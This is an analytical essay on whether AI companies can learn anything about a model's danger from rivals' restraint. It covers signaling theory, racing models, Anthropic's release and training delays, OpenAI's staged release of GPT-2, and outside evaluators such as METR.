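Even ordinary differences in preferences can make learning from refusals harmful. Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, examined 9,384 decisions by patients in Texas who were offered a kidney from a dead donor. The transplant system offers each kidney to one patient after another, so a patient far down the list knows that everyone above has refused it, but doesn't know why. They may have thought the kidney was poor, found it a bad match for their tissue, or preferred to wait for a better one. Zhang found that patients treated earlier refusals as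 evidence of poor quality and became more likely to refuse too. At the time, more than 10% of kidneys from dead donors in the United States went to waste despite a severe shortage.

Zhang also compared 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from the same donor. On average, the kidney accepted earlier went to the 30th patient on the list and the other to the 45th. This proves little by itself, since grouping the kidneys by which was accepted earlier made some gap inevitable. The better evidence is that a statistical model in which patients learn from refusals fitted the data best, even compared with a model in which all the patients had negative information missing from the data. In Zhang's simulations, patients made much better use of the kidneys when they knew the reasons for earlier refusals.

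### Why going ahead is also ambiguous

If restraint doesn't prove that a company is worried, going ahead doesn't prove that it is unworried. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race between two actors to deploy an AI that can do everything people can. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the AI is safe, wins a prize *V*. The AI is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both actors suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

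first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe has the same effect on both payoffs, so it cancels out when an actor compares them. The actor does better by going first whenever the prize exceeds *I*/*π*, however severe the catastrophe would be. But it expects a net gain only if the prize exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where an actor deploys even though it expects a net loss.

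For example, suppose that deployment costs 10, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost 100. The actor will race for any prize above 12.5, although it needs a prize of 37.5 to break even. With a prize of 20, it expects to lose 14 if it deploys first and 20 if its rival does. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the break-even prize rises to 262.5, but the actor still races for any prize above 12.5. A competitor who saw it deploy could not tell whether it expected a catastrophe to cost 100 or 1,000.

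An actor that distrusts its rival has even more reason to race. If it thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 75%, its threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25, because going first now also reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the loss from a catastrophe were 200 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to zero, and the actor would deploy for no prize. Such an actor can therefore cause confounded learning. In an extreme case, this worried racer would deploy on unfavorable evidence and wait on favorable evidence. If each rival were equally likely to be a worried racer or an ordinary cautious lab, a rival's restraint would have a likelihood ratio of 1. If one rival in five were a worried racer, the ratio would be 1.86, and the optimist's confidence after four rivals held back would be 20%.

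These results assume that if the actor waits, its rival will deploy. In the pivotal case, every rival has held back, so an actor that also holds back avoids the catastrophe, at least for now. It should then go ahead only if the prize exceeds the break-even figure, which rises with the severity of a catastrophe. The paper finds the same for a nuclear standoff, where waiting means survival. So worry is a plausible reason for a lone company to go ahead mainly when the company expects its rivals' restraint to end soon, as it often will because the leading American developers are only months apart.

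A company's position in the race also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either race to build superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard races, although a catastrophe would be equally bad for both. The leader is likely to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. If companies behave the same way, one may hold back while another goes ahead, even if they agree about the danger.

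Seeing how a rival's release turns out doesn't necessarily show how risky it was. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, study people who see the results of others' choices but not the choices themselves. A parent who notices that few children are sick can't tell whether the disease is mild or most families have vaccinated against a dangerous one. Similarly, if a rival releases a model without incident, an AI company that can't see the rival's safeguards may not know whether they prevented harm or the model posed little risk. Danenberg and Wolitzky find that in such cases accurate private information can prevent people from learning from one another, because it makes their choices harder to predict.

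### Estimating other motives case by case

The usual reply to the sceptics is that even weak evidence counts. At *r* = 0.8, four rivals' restraint still lowers the optimist's confidence from 75% to 66%, which would stop a company that required 70% before a release.

Other motives can also be evidence of danger. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer may press a company to hold back because of its own information about a model. If such pressures hold back each rival 50% of the time when the step is dangerous but 30% when it is safe, the optimist's confidence is 21% after four rivals hold back. It would be 44% if the pressures applied half the time in either case.

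Rivals also don't have to be altruistic for their restraint to be informative. The countries in Roussel and colleagues' model care only about their own interests, yet both pause once they expect that losing control of a superintelligence would harm them enough. A company whose owners and staff would suffer in a catastrophe has a selfish reason to avoid one.

The optimist can also estimate *r* separately for each rival and each decision. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* similarly recommends that anyone with a new idea ask whether others have already thought of it and, if so, why they haven't acted. Insiders sometimes supply part of the answer. Liu cites a press report, based on more than 20 insiders, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were no longer sure their companies' unreleased models were safe to release. This report counts against the theory that the warnings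 are only marketing.

Outsiders can often find out whether a rival had a comparable model, whether a law prevented it from acting, whether waiting was profitable, and whether it kept using the model itself. The answers for even one company can matter a great deal. If *r* is 0.8 for three of the four rivals, but the optimist learns that the fourth had a finished model and no reason except danger to withhold it, the optimist's confidence that the step is good falls from 66% to 42%.

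## The view that only costly restraint is informative

Some researchers think a lab's restraint is informative only if a company that wasn't worried would have found it too expensive. Outsiders should therefore look, they say, for cases where a lab loses money by withholding a finished model and has no reason to withhold it except danger. Economists call such an action a costly signal. It is evidence of what the sender believes because a sender without that belief would not accept the loss.

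### How a price separates worried labs from unworried ones

The theory goes back to the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in Spence's model can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive worker is worth 1. Each unit of education costs an unproductive worker 1 but a productive worker only 0.5, because productive workers find studying easier. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, a productive worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. An unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they don't get the education. Employers can then tell the two apart even if the education taught nobody anything.

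Withholding a model can work the same way. Suppose withholding loses a lab $300 million in sales but gains it $200 million in goodwill from customers, employees and regulators. An unworried lab would end up $100 million worse off, so it releases the model. A worried lab also values preventing harm at $150 million, so it would end up $50 million better off and withholds the model. Anyone who knows these figures can conclude that a lab that withholds is worried.

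If the goodwill is worth $400 million instead, both labs do better by withholding, and an observer learns nothing from their restraint. Restraint can also be too expensive. If the lost sales rise to $400 million while the goodwill stays at $200 million, even the worried lab releases its model.

| Lost sales | Goodwill | Unworried lab's gain from withholding | Worried lab's gain from withholding | Who withholds |
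|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $200m | −$100m | +$50m | Only the worried lab |
| $300m | $400m | +$100m | +$250m | Both |
| $400m | $200m | −$200m | −$50m | Neither |

If *L* is the lost sales, *G* the goodwill and *H* the value a worried lab puts on the avoided harm, withholding separates the two labs only when

*G* < *L* < *G* + *H*.

An outsider who knows the costs but not *H* can still work out a minimum for *H*. In the first row, restraint costs $100 million after goodwill, so a lab that withholds must value the avoided harm at $100 million or more. That could mean a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage or a 0.01% chance of $1 trillion. The minimum applies to the probability multiplied by the severity, so a rival that wants to know the probability alone has to guess how bad the lab thinks the harm would be.

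Even a perfect signal shows only what the lab believes, and the lab may be wrong. In the example of the five labs, one rival's restraint has a likelihood ratio of 3 if only worried labs withhold, and 1 if all labs do, worried or not.

Goodwill also depends on what people think restraint means. If customers admire it as a sign of worry, they should admire it less once unworried labs copy it. Suppose half of all labs are worried. A lab that withholds earns $400 million in goodwill if customers are certain it is worried, and proportionally less as they become less sure. If every lab withheld, customers would be only 50% sure, so goodwill would drop to $200 million and unworried labs would go back to releasing. If only worried labs withheld, goodwill would return to $400 million and every unworried lab would want to withhold too.

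The two pressures balance when a third of the unworried labs withhold. Three quarters of the labs that withhold are then worried, so goodwill is worth $300 million and an unworried lab gains nothing by switching. A rival's restraint is about 1.67 times as likely if the step is bad as if it is good. After four rivals hold back, the optimist is 28% confident that the step is good, compared with 4% if only worried labs withheld and 75% if all labs withheld, worried or not.

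AI labs compete, so a lab that could frighten its rivals into waiting would gain by exaggerating the danger. If the labs all shared one goal, as the agents in the unilateralist's curse do, none would have a reason to mislead the others. They could then believe what each lab said about the danger, whether or not its restraint was costly.

### Four kinds of cost

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signaling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They wrote mainly for policymakers, but one of their three case studies is about companies that release language models. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will damage the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if it backs down. They describe four mechanisms for sending such signals, which differ in when the sender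 incurs the cost.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | Public pledges to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | From the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Long-term verification of AI systems; tools to account for the use of chips in data centers |
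| Reducible costs | Up front, with a chance to recover the money later | Research on interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand |

This definition is looser than Spence's, because it doesn't require that a sender with different beliefs would find the signal too costly to send. A testing facility costs an unworried lab as much as a worried one, and the unworried lab might build it anyway to win government contracts. Reducible costs are especially easy to justify on commercial grounds, since a company that understands its models better can probably improve them faster. Installment costs are more informative because a lab that withholds a finished model loses more sales every week, so a long delay implies more worry than a short one.

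CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from firms in other countries. An outsider who misjudges how much a company thinks it loses from a delay will also misjudge how worried the company is.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four mechanisms to ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They say such signals can fail because the sender's power may grow or its aims may change. An aggressive country could feign restraint until AI gives it a decisive advantage and then break its promise, and a sum that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. A country's aims may change because new people take charge or because the same people come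 to want different things.

Patell and Guest write about states, but companies have both problems. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. The $100 million net loss that deterred the unworried lab in the example would be less than 0.1% of that. Anthropic's owners also changed when it sold shares to the public in November.

### Claude in 2022

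The main example of corporate restraint in *Decoding Intentions* is Anthropic's delay in releasing its first chatbot. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but did not release Claude until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

Anthropic explained its reasons that same month in a public statement of its views on AI safety. It had chosen to use Claude for safety research first, and it was now releasing the model because the gap between Claude and what was already public had narrowed. It had also delayed the release to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities. *Who is Helen Toner the Australian woman ousted from the board* notes that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner cite this motive. By contrast, they criticize OpenAI because ChatGPT's launch created a sense of urgency at companies such as Google and prompted competitors to speed up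 or bypass their safety and ethics reviews.

*Decoding Intentions* argues that by waiting to release Claude until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. The paper classes the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. The Decoder quotes the passage in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

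The delay fits the theory less neatly than this suggests. The relevant cost is the one Anthropic expected at the time, and in the summer of 2022 nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. The sacrifice looks enormous only in hindsight, after ChatGPT's success. Anthropic also didn't explain the delay until it was over, so a rival deciding what to do in 2022 could not have learned much from it. Some forum commenters have speculated that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude and that this hastened ChatGPT's release. If so, OpenAI took Anthropic's unreleased model as a sign that a competitor was close behind.

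Anthropic's stated worry was about the race between companies, so even a rival that fully believed it would not have learned whether a chatbot was likely to harm its users. Releasing Claude after ChatGPT fits that worry, since holding Claude back could no longer prevent a race that ChatGPT had already started. The same timing would also fit a company that planned to let a competitor launch first and then follow quickly.

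The report had consequences for Toner, a co-author who was on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing an email seen by The New York Times, reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her for putting OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," Altman wrote. According to a New Yorker account that The Decoder summarizes, Altman then approached directors one by one about replacing Toner, and when they compared notes, they found that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting the idea. Altman reportedly called his approach ham-fisted but denied that it was manipulative.

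The board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner left the board. In May 2024, Toner accused Altman of lying to other directors after the paper came out to push her off the board. But Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, also quotes Toner as saying that the board had already been "talking pretty seriously" about firing him, so the paper was at most one of several causes of the firing.

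The quarrel does support the worked example's assumption that a reputation for restraint is worth money. Altman thought a comparison favorable to Anthropic in a policy paper for specialists could hurt OpenAI with a regulator.

A different argument began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than its competitors' best models. Some people who had followed the company said it had led them to believe it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Others replied that it had never publicly promised this. The 2023 statement had expressed a wish not to accelerate progress but set no limit on what Anthropic would build. A commitment constrains a company only if other people can tell when the company has broken it, and in this case they disagreed about whether Anthropic had made one.

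### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic made more definite promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, including a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 removed that commitment, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic replaced it with goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. It also recast some safeguards as industry-wide recommendations. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) observes that Anthropic emphasized safety when it was far from the frontier and loosened its constraints once it was competing directly with OpenAI and Google. Patell and Guest describe this as the problem of growing power.

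Accounts differ on how Anthropic's restraint under the new policy depends on rivals. According to TBPN Digest, Anthropic may release a model it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. But Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes a different condition, via Axios: Anthropic will hold back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

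If a rival caught up in private but released nothing, the quoted condition would free Anthropic to go ahead, but TBPN Digest's paraphrase would not. If a rival released a dangerous model while Anthropic was still well ahead, the quoted condition would still bind Anthropic. The quoted wording is better evidence than a paraphrase, and it depends on Anthropic's own opinion of its lead, which outsiders can't check.

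In June 2026, Anthropic added a stricter condition for a broader slowdown, under which it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* attributes this condition to *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a clause about rivals, but it covers the level of safeguards rather than a pause. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

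These conditions affect what outsiders can infer. Under OpenAI's clause, one company's optimism can lead another to lower its requirements, so two companies that both go ahead may not have decided independently. Under Anthropic's policy, a decision to go ahead could mean either that Anthropic thinks a model is safe or that it thinks it has lost its lead.

Restraint is easier to interpret when a company is free to abandon it. A company that holds back because of an old promise may no longer be worried and may just want to avoid the embarrassment of breaking its word. Anthropic's revision therefore makes its pledges less informative but makes its later decisions to hold back, including its withholding of Mythos, somewhat more informative.

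It is hard to tell how much the revision cost Anthropic. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month as the revision, at a valuation of $380 billion. An outside grader had cut the policy's score in October 2025, before the company's value rose by more than $900 billion. Fast-growing sales could explain that rise, so the figures don't prove that investors were indifferent. But any financial penalty was too small to see, and a pledge that a company can drop at so little cost does little to distinguish worried labs from unworried ones.

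### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a six-week training delay that moved the start of pretraining from November to January. He said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

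Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. But a day later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that in its model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The two claims are compatible because they are about different things. Amodei compares six weeks with Anthropic's lead over its competitors. If the lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up about half of it. The AI Futures Project estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January can begin from a more advanced point than a November run would have. By the group's estimate, the delay postpones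 dangerous capabilities by only about 5% of the six weeks, or roughly two days.

The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in capabilities research to matter more, if the company maintains it throughout AI's takeover of AI research. The wait would then postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The total delay can exceed two weeks because the wait applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next. Amodei wants legislation to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

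The delay's value as a signal, though, depends on what it costs Anthropic, which neither the six weeks nor the 2 to 3 days measures. A delay can be expensive for a company and have little effect on the world, or the reverse. Anthropic's current products stay on sale, as Rojas notes, so it loses only the extra revenue it would have earned by releasing the next model sooner. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, launching it six weeks late would cost roughly $800 million. The true figure could be far lower if research done in the meantime produces a better model, or far higher if a competitor takes the lead and keeps it.

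Before the essay appeared, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported on October 26. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company did so to better protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth.

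The delay mentioned in the prospectus may be the one in Amodei's essay or an earlier one. Either way, the disclosure makes the claim of a real cost more believable, because a company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus. It also shows that Anthropic disclosed at least one delay while it was still trying to sell the shares. This weakens the suspicion that it hid the news until it had the investors' money because it expected the share price to suffer. The essay's timing might otherwise raise that suspicion, since Amodei published it 11 days after the shares began trading, in an offering that raised $81 billion according to the Associated Press.

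Anthropic has an incentive to tell critics of the AI industry that it will make sacrifices for safety, and to tell investors that it won't. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make such sacrifices, and concluded that the company would not pace AI development on its own. A delay that Anthropic reports even to investors is therefore better evidence than a promise it makes only in essays.

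### What observers made of Anthropic's motives

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds to Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice, for reasons outsiders can't easily see. A forced delay would show little about how worried Anthropic is.

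Readers of StanislavKrym's post on LessWrong suggested several motives for Anthropic's six-week delay. One thought Anthropic had less to fear from Chinese companies than before, because American labs had made distillation harder, and added that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost less ground by delaying than it seemed to, because its rivals had been slowed too. Another reader noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress took office, and feared a "fake out."

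Other readers defended the announcement on the same page. One argued that Anthropic would not give up people's trust for the small advantage of a fake pause, at least until superintelligence was only months away. This is the tied-hands mechanism, and the exception for those last months matches Patell and Guest's warning about growing power. Another reader expected an employee to expose the company if it used the delay as cover for racing ahead. The transfer of more than 100 technical staff makes such exposure more plausible, since all of them would know whether their work had changed.

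Johnson reads the delay partly as an attempt to nudge other leading companies to call for a larger halt, and notes that it came less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI. A company that hopes to influence its rivals and legislators can gain from a visible sacrifice even if it considers its next model fairly safe. In the worked example, that gain belongs with goodwill, as does any benefit to the share price, which jumped when Anthropic announced its pause on releases. If Anthropic expected these benefits to exceed the cost, the delay would not distinguish a worried company from an unworried one.

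Amodei openly wants responsible behavior to benefit the companies that practice it. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top." He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

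This may be a good way to spread safety measures, but it makes them less useful as signals. When only Anthropic adopts a practice, at a real cost, outsiders can infer that it is probably worried about the danger. When recruits and customers reward the practice enough, every company adopts it, including those that aren't worried.

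## The view that developers should ask and inspect instead of inferring

A lab that wants to know why its rivals are holding back could ask them and, if that works, avoid guessing at their motives. Bostrom and colleagues call such pooling of data and reasoning the "collective deliberation model" and regard it as a first line of defense against the unilateralist's curse.

The example of the five labs shows how much honest answers help. Suppose other motives would hold back each rival half the time. After all four rivals have held back, the optimist is then 44% confident that the step is good. If wrongly holding back and wrongly proceeding are equally bad, the optimist should hold back too, with a 44% chance that this is a mistake. Now suppose it can ask each rival for its test results.

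| Rivals whose tests were unfavorable | Chance of hearing this | Optimist's confidence that the step is good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 75% |
| 1 | 16% | 96% |
| 0 | 6% | over 99% |

The optimist should now go ahead if at least two rivals had favorable tests. Its chance of making a mistake falls from 44% to about 13%.

In this example, the labs agree once they pool their evidence, because they started with the same beliefs. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a more general result: perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs, and who all know one another's conclusions, can't disagree. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people doubt whether this applies to real disputes. They add that communication takes time and money, that the actors may not know who the others are, and that sharing the information may be the step in dispute. Competing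 labs may also answer dishonestly.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

AI developers ran into several of these obstacles in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI attributed this to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology." Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. Many people in the press and on Twitter called it a publicity stunt.

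OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the different models.

| Size of model (parameters) | Release in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company published its largest model partly because it was only slightly more convincing than the one before it. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

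Other developers held back too. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had publicly released a full-size model. On the naive calculation, which treats each decision as independent, restraint by even five such groups would multiply the odds of danger by 243. But these developers were partly following one another, so their restraint was much weaker evidence than that. Two teams had explicitly adopted staged releases similar to OpenAI's, and AI21 released only a small version of its own text generator, which it described as equivalent in size to the models that others had already made public.

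OpenAI found the conversations difficult because they required talking candidly about proprietary systems, and because it was unclear whom to contact at another organization or what process to follow.

Even a frank conversation with OpenAI would have revealed only what it believed. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay by Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later moved to Anthropic. Clark compares the release decision to trading in financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right.

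### Why Connor Leahy did not publish his copy

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2. Google gave him free computing power, and he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. On June 6, 2019, Leahy (2019) announced that he would publish the model on July 1 and invited people to convince him he was wrong. A week later, he announced he would not publish it.

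*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post named after Leahy's essay explaining his decision, quotes his reasons at length. Clark and two colleagues at OpenAI talked to him for an hour. He learned that the company had debated the release more than its announcement suggested, and Clark told him a lot about the model's possible dangers. These conversations weakened some of his beliefs, but he still "wasn't really convinced to not release."

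Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He now argued that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers need shared safety norms before that happens. In his view, they should be able to delay a release without ridicule, and others should respect their concerns even if the concerns prove mistaken. He still stood by most of what he had written in favor of publishing. So he held back mainly to support a norm, and what he had learned about the danger was at most a secondary reason.

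Two other points complicate this account. Leahy's copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, so publishing it would have changed little, and he agreed in a comment that withholding it was symbolic. A reader of the LessWrong post suspected that Leahy gave in because important people had treated him with respect. The post's author replied that an hour with friendly people from OpenAI, who had more prestige than anyone else involved, had not changed Leahy's decision.

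Leahy's explanation shows that his decision not to publish his copy was very weak evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous, though someone who knew only that he had a copy and didn't publish it might have counted this as further evidence. The norm he adopted also makes restraint in general less informative, because people who follow it hold back out of respect for someone else's concerns. The more researchers follow it, the more their decisions depend on whoever raised the concern first.

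Collective deliberation partly succeeded in this case. Talking changed what Leahy did, though it didn't settle whether GPT-2 was dangerous. Shlegeris confirmed that he wouldn't have talked to Leahy if Leahy hadn't gone public. But a group has to persuade every member, and students at Brown University later published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

### What companies report about themselves

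In 2026, outsiders can read much more about what companies believe. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, covers February to July in 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

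Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of Anthropic estimating both the total risk from its models and the risk they add given that other developers' models already exist. A rival needs to know which estimate a decision was based on. A company that releases a model only because similar ones are already available may still think the model is dangerous.

Reports of this kind are limited evidence of what a company thinks. The August report covers models up to July 15, so it was a month out of date when it appeared. A company can also be wrong about its own risks. Anthropic raised its estimate for some chemical and biological risks after finding an eleven-month gap in its safeguards. A rival that asked about those risks during those months would have received an honest but overly optimistic answer.

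Outside reviewers have disagreed with the reasoning too. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and questions.

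Another approach is to put the same questions to every company. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, includes a 34-question survey. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing policies, six about external testing before release and three about internal use. Of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. All four received overall grades of D- or F, so the survey lacks answers from the companies whose safety practices most worry the reviewers.

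The index also finds that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI give the public reassurances that their companies' conduct doesn't match, and it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy" for safety practice. These findings are a reason to keep looking at what companies do even when they are willing to talk, and to let outsiders check what they say.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers have also let outsiders inspect their models. In 2019, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the full GPT-2 before its release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the worry that auditors who publish unflattering results could lose their early access to a model, and suggests that a neutral board could decide who gets access.

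Evaluators now also examine the companies themselves. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR employees had nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The companies have varying control over what these embedded evaluators publish.

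| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Close to what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
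| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

A company's formal powers over an outside review are a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review but made no redactions. Two weeks later, it redacted a great deal from an assessment whose reviewers had much greater access.

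### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

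METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

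METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR found no bottleneck holding back further progress.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

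METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report, which shows how far a company's published estimate can differ from its internal one. The public version put the acceleration from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

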